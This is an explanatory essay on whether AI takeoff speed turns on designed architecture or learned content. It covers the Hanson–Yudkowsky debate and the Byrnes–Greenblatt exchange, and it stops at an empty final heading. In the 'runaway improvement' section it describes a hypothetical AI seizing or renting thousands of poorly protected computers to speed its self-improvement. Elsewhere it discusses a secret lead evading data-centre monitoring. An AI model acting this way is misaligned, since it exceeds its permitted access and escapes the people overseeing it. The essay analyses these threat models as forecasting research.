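# Does AI takeoff speed depend on architecture or on learned content?

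## What the question asks: takeoff speed, architecture and learned content

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts from days to a couple of years, and a slow one lasts many years or decades. The length matters because developers make today's systems safer by finding a fault, patching it and trying again with the next version, and a takeoff of a few weeks would leave almost no time for that.

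An AI system combines an architecture, which people design, with learned content, which it acquires through training. Forecasters have used the balance between the two to argue about takeoff speed at least since the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject in 2008. It is not obvious that anyone can work out the speed from where most of a system's complexity lies. If one compact algorithm accounts for intelligence, finding it might change everything within weeks, whereas knowledge seems to accumulate slowly, but the opposite inference sounds just as natural in each case.

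### Ways to measure takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is most often measured in calendar time. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from a roughly human-level system to one far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, listed this scale alongside about a dozen alternatives, after finding that people who argued over "slow" and "fast" often meant different things by the words.

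The start and end points Bostrom uses to measure takeoff are both vague. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI of broadly human ability) within a year or two tend to have a less capable system in mind, so they start measuring takeoff earlier and forecast a longer one. Defining specific milestones can reduce this vagueness. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI research, includes an "automated coder" that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff, and a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that getting from the first milestone to the second would take under a year and a 60% chance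 that it would take under three years.

Those odds date from December 2025. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts concern arrival dates, which people easily confuse with takeoff speed, but together they leave a substantial chance that the second milestone follows the first within months.

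Other definitions concern the shape of progress. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same jump. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, explains that continuity and speed can vary separately: a very rapid rise may still follow a predictable curve, and a rise over decades may contain sudden leaps. Yet people often say "slow" when they mean "smooth". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff might well be faster in calendar time. If useful AI arrives gradually, developers can use it for AI research early, so the gains have longer to feed into further research.

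Takeoff speed can also be measured by economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. Even that requires growth of about 19% a year; at 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, searched the historical record for cases where output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have almost no precedent, and none in recorded economic statistics.

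Cotra prefers to ask how fast physical technology would advance if AI took over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics. The answer is given as the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view that Cotra describes, AI automates AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then follow within days to months. On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to include factories and chip plants, and the world becomes unrecognisable over a number of years. Many sceptics expect neither the fast nor the slow version of these changes.

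The same events can be fast on one of these measures and slow on another. In Cotra's fast scenario, AI would pass from human level to far beyond it before output figures changed at all. Hanson, usually counted in the "slow" camp, has argued that AI could make the economy double every few months, but denies that a single project would outrun everyone else. Calendar time is the measure that bears most directly on the two parts of an AI system. Continuity also matters, because many arguments from architecture predict a jump. But a jump *to* human ability isn't a fast takeoff by itself, since the resulting system might stay at that level for years.

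### How developers build a large language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is made from code, data and compute. The code defines a neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Most leading models are transformers, networks with an "attention" mechanism that helps them pick out the relevant parts of the input. The network's calculations use adjustable numbers called weights. These start out random, so the network produces gibberish at first.

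The data are mostly text, which a program cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, over and over, across an enormous collection of text. A loss function scores the predictions. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the usual one is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

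which is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that the writers actually used. A learning rule then adjusts the weights. In its simplest form, gradient descent, it changes each weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

The derivative gives the direction in which the loss would rise, so the rule moves the weight slightly in the opposite direction. Engineers choose the step size $\eta$, which is a small number. Training a leading model repeats this update for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

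Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train or run a system, or the hardware that performs them. Abilities improve when developers use more compute or use it more efficiently. Software progress is the decline over time in the training compute needed for a given ability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Many writers call it algorithmic progress. Some changes to an algorithm help about equally at every scale, while scale-dependent improvements help more as training compute grows.

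Pre-training is a form of imitation learning, since the model learns by predicting what humans wrote. Post-training changes the same weights further. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, which is still imitation. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, an automatic check or a model of human preferences scores the attempt, and the learning rule makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can discover methods that appear in no human text. Distillation is cheaper. Developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Because this requires an existing model to learn from, distillation on its own spreads abilities more than it extends them.

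The result is a file of weights and the code to run it. The weights usually stay fixed during use, and developers bring a model up to date by training it further or connecting it to a database. With continual learning, the system would keep acquiring lasting knowledge during use, as people do at work.

### Where architecture ends and learned content begins

In the sense that matters for takeoff, architecture means all the fixed parts of a system that people design: the network's structure, the loss function, the learning rule and the training code. Machine-learning researchers usually use the word for the network's structure alone. Learned content is whatever the system acquires from data or experience, and it is stored mainly in the system's weights.

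Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network's knowledge sits in millions of weights. They attribute this difference to the many facts about the world that follow from no general principle. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns tend to hold them. No design would let a system derive these facts, so the information has to come from outside. They find the same division between design and data in the published descriptions of well-known systems like AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. These descriptions refer the reader to the data, then give a compact account of the structure, loss function, learning rule and search method.

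A usable test counts information that people wrote into the system as architecture and information that training put there as learned content. Several things are hard to classify with this test.

Software libraries are one example. Those 100 lines call on packages such as PyTorch, which contain far more code, some of it essential, like the arithmetic of the learning rule. People wrote this code, so it counts as architecture. But a general-purpose library also contains a lot of code that a given model never uses, and counting all of it would make the architecture look more complicated than it is.

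Hyperparameters, the settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers or the step size $\eta$, are also hard to classify as either architecture or learned content. An engineer chooses them, but often by trying dozens of values and keeping whichever worked best, so the final values reflect the data as well as the engineer's judgement.

Specialised data structures are harder still to classify. A chess program might represent the game as an eight-by-eight grid with separate entries for each kind of piece. This representation is a design decision that also contains knowledge about chess.

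Hand-entered content is the extreme case. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, employs people to write common-sense knowledge into a database as formal statements. These statements resemble learned content because they are facts about the world, but they resemble architecture in being written by people. Hand-entered content deserves its own category mainly because each additional fact takes human work, while each additional learned weight does not.

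### The 2020 exchange

In 2020 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the takeoff debate has taken place, proposed measuring the size of a system's content by the number of bits needed to store the learned model, and the size of its architecture by the number of bits of source code. The user was unsure whether to include libraries, and had spent half an hour with the AlphaGo paper without finding either figure. The user also wanted to compare the information that humans inherit with the information in an adult brain, and asked whether any of this was a good way to think about the subject.

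Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about brains and AI safety, asked in reply what the numbers were supposed to show, since takeoff could be fast or slow whether the complexity is in the architecture or in learned content. If almost all of it is in the architecture, takeoff could be fast if the system works badly until every piece is in place, or slow if the pieces are useful one at a time. If almost all of it is in learned content, takeoff would be fast if an AI could deeply understand all of the roughly 50 million books and 100,000 years of YouTube video in 24 hours. But takeoff could also be slow, because perhaps the largest supercomputers can barely run the algorithm, and perhaps it gets slower as it learns more, until it practically stops.

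| Most of the complexity is in | Fast takeoff if | Slow takeoff if |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The parts achieve little until the last one is in place, and then the whole works | Each new part brings a modest gain of its own |
| Learned content | A system can absorb the existing stock of books and video in about a day | Learning strains the available computers and slows down as knowledge grows |

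Byrnes offered these as possibilities and did not claim that they are equally likely. Still, they show that no row of the table determines takeoff speed without a further premise.

For architecture, the premise concerns how the parts depend on one another. Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, call the all-or-nothing case "missing gears". Their example is whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain on a computer, where 99% of the work would presumably yield far less than 99% of the ability. If no such gear is missing, the outcome in their model depends on how many breakthroughs remain. They treat breakthroughs as roughly equal in size, so the last one could advance AI a lot if only a handful remain, but would make little difference if a hundred remain. They acknowledge that they assume equal size for convenience, and the assumption would fail if there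 were one large discovery among ninety-nine small ones.

For learned content, the premise is about hardware. Watching 100,000 years of video in a day means running about 36.5 million times faster than playback speed, whether in one very fast system or in many copies that pool what they learn. The fast and slow cases therefore differ in whether they assume that plenty of spare computing power already exists. Byrnes's fast reader of books would need both of the reserves that the *Takeoff* chapter says could produce a sudden rise: a data overhang, when there is abundant data that current algorithms can't use well, and a hardware overhang, when there are enough chips to run many powerful systems but no software for them.

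The asker argued in reply to Byrnes that size matters. If a 500-line program were enough to start a general AI, a sudden leap would be more plausible, because such a short program has little room for many separate improvements. If the smallest sufficient program ran to gigabytes of source code, progress would more likely come in small pieces. The asker connected the second possibility with Hanson, who had defended Cyc and thought AI would need a large stock of hand-entered knowledge before it could learn well for itself.

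Byrnes answered that the relevant quantity in that case was programmer-hours, meaning how much human work it takes to give a system ability in each particular field. The size of the weights file is irrelevant to this measure. An engineer can change one line of code to give a network 100 hidden layers instead of 10, which makes the network far larger without taking ten times the work.

### Where the bits are and where the difficulty is

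Byrnes's reply relies on distinguishing how much of a system's information is in one part from how much of the difficulty is in that part. This distinction applies to all four cases.

Suppose a system has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, and its essential algorithm fits in 1,000 characters of 8 bits each. The weights come to 1.6 trillion bits and the algorithm to 8,000, or one part in 200 million. The algorithm may still be a significant part of the problem, because something very short can be very hard to find. There are $2^{8000}$, or about $10^{2408}$, different strings of that length, and nearly all of them are useless. Researchers don't search at random, so this count doesn't measure how hard the algorithm would be for them to find. But if everything else were ready, finding those 8,000 bits could be the last obstacle.

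Setting the 100 billion weights takes people comparatively little effort, because at every training step the gradient gives a direction for each weight and no person has to think about any of them. Researchers who want a better learning rule have no such guide. They change a few lines of code, train a model and see whether it does better than the last one, so each training run gives them roughly one answer. Training the weights is still expensive, since acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The difficulty there is getting enough chips, electricity and data, and a brilliant idea removes it only if the idea makes training cheaper.

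Lillicrap and Kording also argue that someone given a trained network, without knowing how it learned, could do little with it beyond the task it already performed. The learning rule, structure and loss function are far more useful for building something different. This recipe therefore has an influence out of proportion to its few bits, but its length is a poor guide to how long it takes to improve it again.

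This weakens the asker's inference from a short program to a few big insights. A short program may be the result of decades of small corrections, since the final code doesn't show the discarded versions. The 100 lines that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind in 2019 drew on a long history of work on network design and training methods. A long program may also be mostly routine work around a single idea. Code length would be a fair proxy for effort if AI progressed the way Cyc does, with people adding facts by hand, because the number of bits would grow with the labour. Automatic learning lets a system gain bits without a matching increase in human labour.

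Takeoff speed depends on which input is scarce when AI reaches roughly human ability, and whether AI can supply more of it. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway version of this process, driven by better software alone while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Martin and Eth list conditions for such an explosion: further improvements must not become steeply harder to find, there must be no ceiling on ability just above the human level, and progress must depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that can't be sped up. A large population of AI researchers might quickly find a missing idea, but they couldn't quickly overcome a shortage of chips unless they found ways to need fewer of them. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from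 matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion dies out and superintelligence comes only after more compute is available.

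## The case that architecture brings a fast takeoff

There are two independent reasons to expect a fast takeoff from better architecture. AI may lack only a few deep insights, each large enough to transform what a system can do. Or a mind may consist of many parts that achieve little until they all work together, so that ability appears abruptly when somebody adds the last one. The first reason doesn't require the second, because a system might improve visibly with each new insight. Nor does the second require the first, because the parts might all be unremarkable on their own.

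Yudkowsky argues mainly from missing insights. Hanson doubts that many powerful ones remain, but he accepts the all-or-nothing picture for whole brain emulation. In 2020, Byrnes listed a fast takeoff from architecture as one of four possibilities. He now expects one, and he argues for it with both ideas. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core whose pieces will look unimpressive until nearly all of them are in place.

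### Yudkowsky's missing insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 blog posts and the transcript of a live 2011 debate on "foom", their word for a very sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. His example of a deep insight is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which. A program can use it to calculate how evidence about one thing should change the probabilities of the others. The method applies to any subject, unlike the separate facts that people type into the Cyc knowledge base.

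In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights of this size were missing, and probably not as many as a hundred. He based this on looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science for what the field could and couldn't explain, counting the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as one insight. He admitted that this was an intuitive judgement. The number matters a great deal to his case, because one team might find several of the last ten insights before anyone else, but could hardly find several hundred of the last thousand.

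Hanson objected that a small project would need a whole series of powerful insights to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that one or two might be enough. The two estimates are compatible if other researchers publish most of the insights and a single team keeps the rest to itself. Yudkowsky described roughly that situation later in the debate.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery in the brain, and their brains have nearly the same areas, yet only humans do science. He compared this to a telephone number, where someone who gets 90% of the digits right still doesn't reach the person. A slightly better design might likewise turn a mediocre AI into a very capable one.

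He pointed out a weakness in this evidence in 2008. Evolution can't build a mechanism that is useless until its last part is added, because every intermediate animal has to survive and reproduce. Five million years is also long enough for many modest changes to add up. He therefore called the comparison only a light suggestion of a threshold. Hanson attributes the same difference to culture. Once language let people pass on what they had discovered, knowledge accumulated over generations, and nothing else about the brain's design needed to change much. On that reading, human success is better evidence for the power of learned content than for that of architecture.

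### Algorithms over hardware

Yudkowsky also argued that better algorithms matter far more than better hardware. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Chess programs like IBM's Deep Blue, which search enormous numbers of possible moves, need exponentially more computing to gain each further step in rank. Human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to their hours of study, which Yudkowsky attributed to their grasp of the game's regularities.

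In 2008 he suspected that a mind roughly comparable to a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, whereas a processor of 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, about ten million times as many. He thought the brain's huge number of parallel connections mostly made up for the slowness of its neurons, so a well-designed program wouldn't need to reproduce them. He acknowledged that the estimate was a rough guess with no real numbers behind it.

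If he was right, the hardware for a fast takeoff was already in people's homes and only the program was missing. Developers now train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but this shows only how much hardware the known algorithms need. It neither refutes nor supports his estimate, which is about the best possible algorithm.

### From a better design to runaway improvement

Missing insights explain a jump in ability, but the jump could end at about human level. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting it to continue is recursive self-improvement. Suppose that researchers of constant ability improve a system at a steady rate $m$. Its ability $y$ then rises in a straight line:

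$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = y_0 + mt.$$

If the system does the research itself, and does it in proportion to its own ability, growth becomes exponential:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = y_0 e^{mt}.$$

With stronger feedback, such as $dy/dt = e^y$, ability becomes infinite at the finite time $t = e^{-y_0}$. Yudkowsky used this equation to illustrate how much the shape of growth might change, not as a literal prediction. He claimed that self-improvement would probably either die out, because each improvement led to too few others, or accelerate sharply. A gradual rise would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

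A sudden supply of computing power could turn the first outcome into the second. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make all its planned changes to itself, but then takes over thousands of poorly protected computers or rents them. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made the AI only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger supply of machines. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself.

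Hanson wasn't persuaded by the equations. He argued that real economies contain dozens of processes that speed one another up, and that together with diminishing returns they nearly always produce ordinary exponential growth. A model that includes only one such loop can show almost any acceleration. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore made the strength of the loop the central question. He called this strength the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gets by putting its computing power and better algorithms back into improving itself. The number of missing insights doesn't determine that return, because ten insights might be enough to reach human ability and the eleventh might be a thousand times harder to find.

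### Why the gains would stay with one project

Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to happen inside a single project, in what he called "a brain in a box in a basement". The AI teams he knew of used published ideas and some published code, but they mostly wrote their own programs and rarely exchanged unpublished work. He thought they resembled species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species. In 2011 he told an audience that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private.

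Once one team had an AI that could improve itself, rival teams would still depend on human brains, which nobody can rewrite. The AI could test changes to its own thinking and copy whichever worked best. Even if the takeoff took two years, the team might keep its lead by keeping the project secret for that long, which Yudkowsky considered difficult but possible.

Hanson pointed out that speed alone wouldn't give one team this lead, because every team can buy fast chips and every team's program can be copied and edited. The lead has to come from an insight that the other teams lack, and it must be powerful enough to help its owner find the next insight sooner than all the others together. Hanson summed up the dispute as a question of how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are. He expected many small ones, which spread between companies as staff move and talk, so each team would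 have some that the others lacked and no team would get far ahead.

Prompted by an audience member, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a quicker passage from below human ability to above it makes a single winner more likely, if everything else about the world moves at the same pace. But a fast takeoff doesn't have to have a single winner. Hanson could imagine the whole economy growing much faster on shared AI technology. The history of language models so far is evidence for his view on this point, since Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and rival companies built their own models on it. Yudkowsky, however, was predicting what would happen after an AI could take over its own improvement.

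### When nothing works until the last part

Hanson, like Martin and Eth, took whole brain emulation as his example of an all-or-nothing technology. An emulation needs a detailed scan of a brain, a good model of how each type of cell behaves and enough computing power to run the result. Once the cell model is good enough, the emulation can do whatever the scanned person could, and its owners can copy it.

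How sudden this would be depends on which of the three ingredients comes last. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and others will have time to catch up. If scanning comes last, Hanson expected a large consortium to pay for the final scan, so no one would be surprised. The danger is greatest if cell modelling comes last, after computers have become cheap, because whoever finishes the model could run many fast copies at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely, because computing would probably still be expensive when the model was finished.

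An emulation copies a person's knowledge together with the design of the brain, so its makers need a great deal of accurate detail but no deep insight into how intelligence works. The example therefore supports a sudden jump but not Yudkowsky's ten insights. It also depends on copying a finished brain, whereas people building a new kind of AI can add parts in whichever order gives them something useful along the way.

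### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

By 2025, few AI safety researchers still expected a small team to produce superintelligence with little warning. Most assumed that large language models would improve more or less continuously until they reached superintelligence. Byrnes disagreed, observing that groups of people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue on their own. Language models couldn't do this without human help, and he predicted that they never would, whatever developers added to them.

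He therefore expects a different kind of learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He cites the human brain as an existence proof, since its design must fit in a fairly small genome and seems to depend heavily on one learning algorithm repeated across the cortex. He thinks language models lack this core and that developers compensate with enormous computing power and laborious engineering for each new field.

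A language model needs more preparation for a new job than a person does. To make one run a restaurant, Byrnes would expect developers to collect the emails and files of successful restaurateurs, or to build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A person can start work and learn on the job. People can also learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, without any redesign of their brains. A single AI design with the same ability would make most of this job-specific engineering unnecessary. It would still start out knowing nothing about many subjects, but it could learn them unaided.

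An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he points to useful inventions that people could have made much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. In 2025 he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, but whose proof he thought might be elegant. These examples show only that people could have missed a simple core, so Byrnes needs the evidence from the brain to argue that one exists.

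### From irrelevance to superintelligence in thirty person-years

Byrnes expects that reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new type of AI becomes clearly relevant to general intelligence, for example by doing valuable intellectual work that language models can't do. Thirty person-years is two years' work for fifteen people. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, where by his reading the same progress takes millions of person-years.

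He explains the small number with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so it began with random moves and had to discover everything a beginner knows. Building a system that could reach the level of a good human player this way took a lot of work. Getting from there to far above any human level took little extra work, because the same process kept running.

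Language models became useful early because they picked up a great deal of human knowledge by imitation, but Byrnes thinks that imitation does little to help them go beyond what people already know. His new type of AI would not have this early advantage. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent, such as a failure to form new concepts, would also stop it from learning language or doing useful research. So by the time it impressed anyone, its developers would have removed nearly all the obstacles to superintelligence.

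After that, he sees plenty of easy improvements. Developers could give the system more artificial neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or make copies that pool what they learn. He also expects neuroscience to help. Something like 100,000 papers describe details of the brain that nobody knows how to use, and a broad understanding of how the brain learns would show researchers which ones to copy.

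He therefore estimates that takeoff would last zero to two years in calendar time. Zero is possible because a single training run might start below the threshold of relevance and end above human ability, perhaps within the same week. The developers could choose to go slowly only if they had a large lead and kept the algorithm secret, and he thinks going slowly would add months rather than years.

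Byrnes doesn't need recursive self-improvement to get this speed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the pace of a takeoff as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. *AI 2027* expects recalcitrance to be high and to keep rising, but expects automated researchers to increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, so an ordinary small team could supply enough effort. He thinks AI that improves itself might shorten the last part of the takeoff, but that the decisive step will be over by the time AI can do excellent research. His case differs from Yudkowsky's in this respect, so evidence of weak returns to automated AI research would count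 much more against Yudkowsky than against Byrnes.

### Who could build it, and with how much warning

Byrnes's guess about hardware resembles Yudkowsky's. He thinks something like one consumer gaming chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022, which is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations if GPT-4's roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ is the reference. He expects researchers to use about ten of the data-centre chips that were standard in 2025 and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. This roughly agrees with his compute estimate, because ten such chips, each performing about $10^{15}$ operations a second, would need a little over three weeks at full speed.

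One commenter estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Byrnes's figure is fifteen times smaller. Another commenter objected that a brain has around 100 trillion connections, so storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming chip. This commenter assumed that an artificial system would need one number per connection, but nobody knows whether it would. Byrnes's estimate depends on equally uncertain views about what the brain computes.

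If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew the algorithm. Governments that monitor giant data centres would be watching the wrong places. He expects the decisive research to consist of small experiments, published openly but read by hardly anyone outside a niche field.

He illustrated the all-or-nothing idea in 2026 by comparing language models to aeroplanes and the new type of AI to a rocket. Inventing a heat-resistant tile for a spacecraft is progress towards space, but the tile doesn't improve any aeroplane and may have no commercial use. Similarly, a piece of the new algorithm might not raise a language model's test scores, so most people would dismiss it. Superintelligence could then arrive while its developers were still testing, before they had released any product.

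These arguments don't establish when the takeoff will start. In 2025 Byrnes thought the new type of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, but stressed that nobody knew.

### Greenblatt's reply: weaker versions come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that researchers would have a poor version of the new algorithm long before the finished one. Developers would combine it with language models, or train it on human data, and run it on the largest computers they had. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The new method might speed up progress considerably, but people would have advance warning.

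He also denied that a simple core implies quick development. About thirty pages could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to develop today's models. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's insights. In an answer he developed in 2026, Byrnes argued that language models needed a long series of improvements because they depend on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI wouldn't share that dependence.

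Greenblatt then examined the AlphaZero analogy using figures from a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. Between hours 15 and 40, its playing strength rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best, while the total computation used grew less than threefold. But he warned that comparing points within one run can exaggerate the speed of improvement, partly because a program trained specifically to reach the lower level would have needed less computation to get there.

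After allowing for this, he estimated that each tenfold increase in compute raised the program's Go ability by two to four human standard deviations. Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the human median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take roughly 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI that matches top human experts in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take 4.6 tenfold increases, or nearly 40,000 times the compute.

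| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute from skilled to strongly superhuman |
|---|---|
| 2–4 standard deviations (AlphaGo Zero) | About 30 to 300 times |
| 1.2 standard deviations (Greenblatt's expectation for general AI) | About 40,000 times |

The second number is large, but it doesn't prove that takeoff would be slow. A group that began with ten chips could in principle move to a data centre with 400,000. But the work would then no longer be small, cheap or easy to hide, and if the system already needed a data centre to match skilled humans, there would be no extra chips to add.

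Byrnes rejected mixing in human data. He argued that someone who automatically repeated what they had heard another person say in the same situation, instead of asking what it meant, would probably find it harder to understand anything. Brains benefit from predicting what others will say, but unlike language models, they don't turn those predictions directly into their own behaviour. Greenblatt replied that language models do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better at quite different tasks. He added that, regardless of how brains work, engineers only need to find *some* way to get value from human data, and would have strong reason to look for one.

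Byrnes also offered another comparison drawn from Go. Language models might correspond to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were respectable players, and the new type of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this suggests a more gradual takeoff than Byrnes describes, in which language models first take over a substantial share of human work, and a new method then overtakes the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources. Two years would still be fast, but the takeoff wouldn't come unexpectedly from a small group with few resources.

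### What would slow it down?

Christiano suggested that if speed, size or copying gives AI a large advantage, developers will exploit it early to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, so it won't produce a jump after human level. Byrnes's best argument against a smooth path is his reply that this can't be true of every ingredient at once, because something has to hold the system back. That bottleneck must allow the system to do impressive new work yet keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of effort, and Byrnes couldn't think of anything that fits.

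Greenblatt suggested that the new algorithm could be inefficient at first. An early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. Researchers would have to improve its efficiency gradually, and the supply of chips would limit what they could do in the meantime. This fits Byrnes's description if the algorithm does start out that inefficient.

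Another commenter suggested that the brain may depend on about twenty separate innovations. A few of them might produce an AI that is expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and researchers would then have to find the rest one at a time. The commenter argued, as Yudkowsky had acknowledged in 2008, that evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared. It would therefore be odd if the first nineteen had no effect until the twentieth appeared.

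Another response compares copying the brain to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine from simpler machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Similarly, even if the brain evolved gradually, AI researchers copying it might not see gradual progress. But engineers who understood the pieces could choose to build a simpler engine first, and they would have good commercial reasons to do so.

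Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well. He claims only that it won't do anything impressive until it is nearly finished, and he measures "impressive" against what language models can already do. This makes his interval shorter partly by definition. As language models improve, a new type of AI has to be better to count as impressive, so the remaining distance to superintelligence shrinks even if research on it proceeds at the same pace. The thirty person-years from that point to superintelligence could follow decades of visible but unexciting progress. Byrnes could therefore be right about his interval even if AI as a whole takes much longer to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

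The bottleneck argument shows that anyone who expects smooth progress has to name a bottleneck, and Greenblatt named a plausible one. Neither Greenblatt nor Byrnes can check whether the algorithm has that bottleneck, because nobody has found the algorithm. The fact that Byrnes can't name an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists while the design is unknown, since engineers usually discover the obstacles in a new technology by trying to build it.

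### Byrnes's revised view in 2026

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said he had been wrong to predict that language models would "plateau", a word that implies they stop improving in every respect. He noted that chess programs still get better at chess, though no one expects them to run companies. He now says that language models will never match a human brain in certain respects, however much they improve in others. He also said that, if forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated what the models could do by 2026.

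The limit Byrnes now emphasises is in language models' ability to keep building new knowledge. Human history suggests that millions of people sealed off from outside help for thousands of years would invent language, mathematics and industry, each generation building on the last. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models in the same position would do anything similar. They might reach a new mathematical concept from what they already know, but they would have to keep it in their context window, the limited amount of material a model can take into account at once. He doubts that they could build years of further ideas on it there. People store new ideas in their brains, while a model's weights usually stay fixed.

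This claim is more careful than "plateau" and much harder to refute. The test is whether the models could found a field and develop it for decades without people, so even a proof of a famous conjecture wouldn't settle it. A language model could also take over most paid work and still fail that test. Byrnes allowed for this when he said he had no firm view on how many jobs the models would replace.

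He still expects the new type of AI to go from almost unknown to radically superhuman within a year or two, or less, with or without recursive self-improvement. He added that he expects the missing insight to be a better way of learning how the world works, with ordinary reinforcement learning on top, rather than an exotic new form of reinforcement learning. If that is correct, companies already have much of the rest of the system, and a single improvement might make it far more powerful. They would also be well placed to notice an early version of that improvement and use it, as Greenblatt expects.

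## The case that many small improvements bring a slow takeoff

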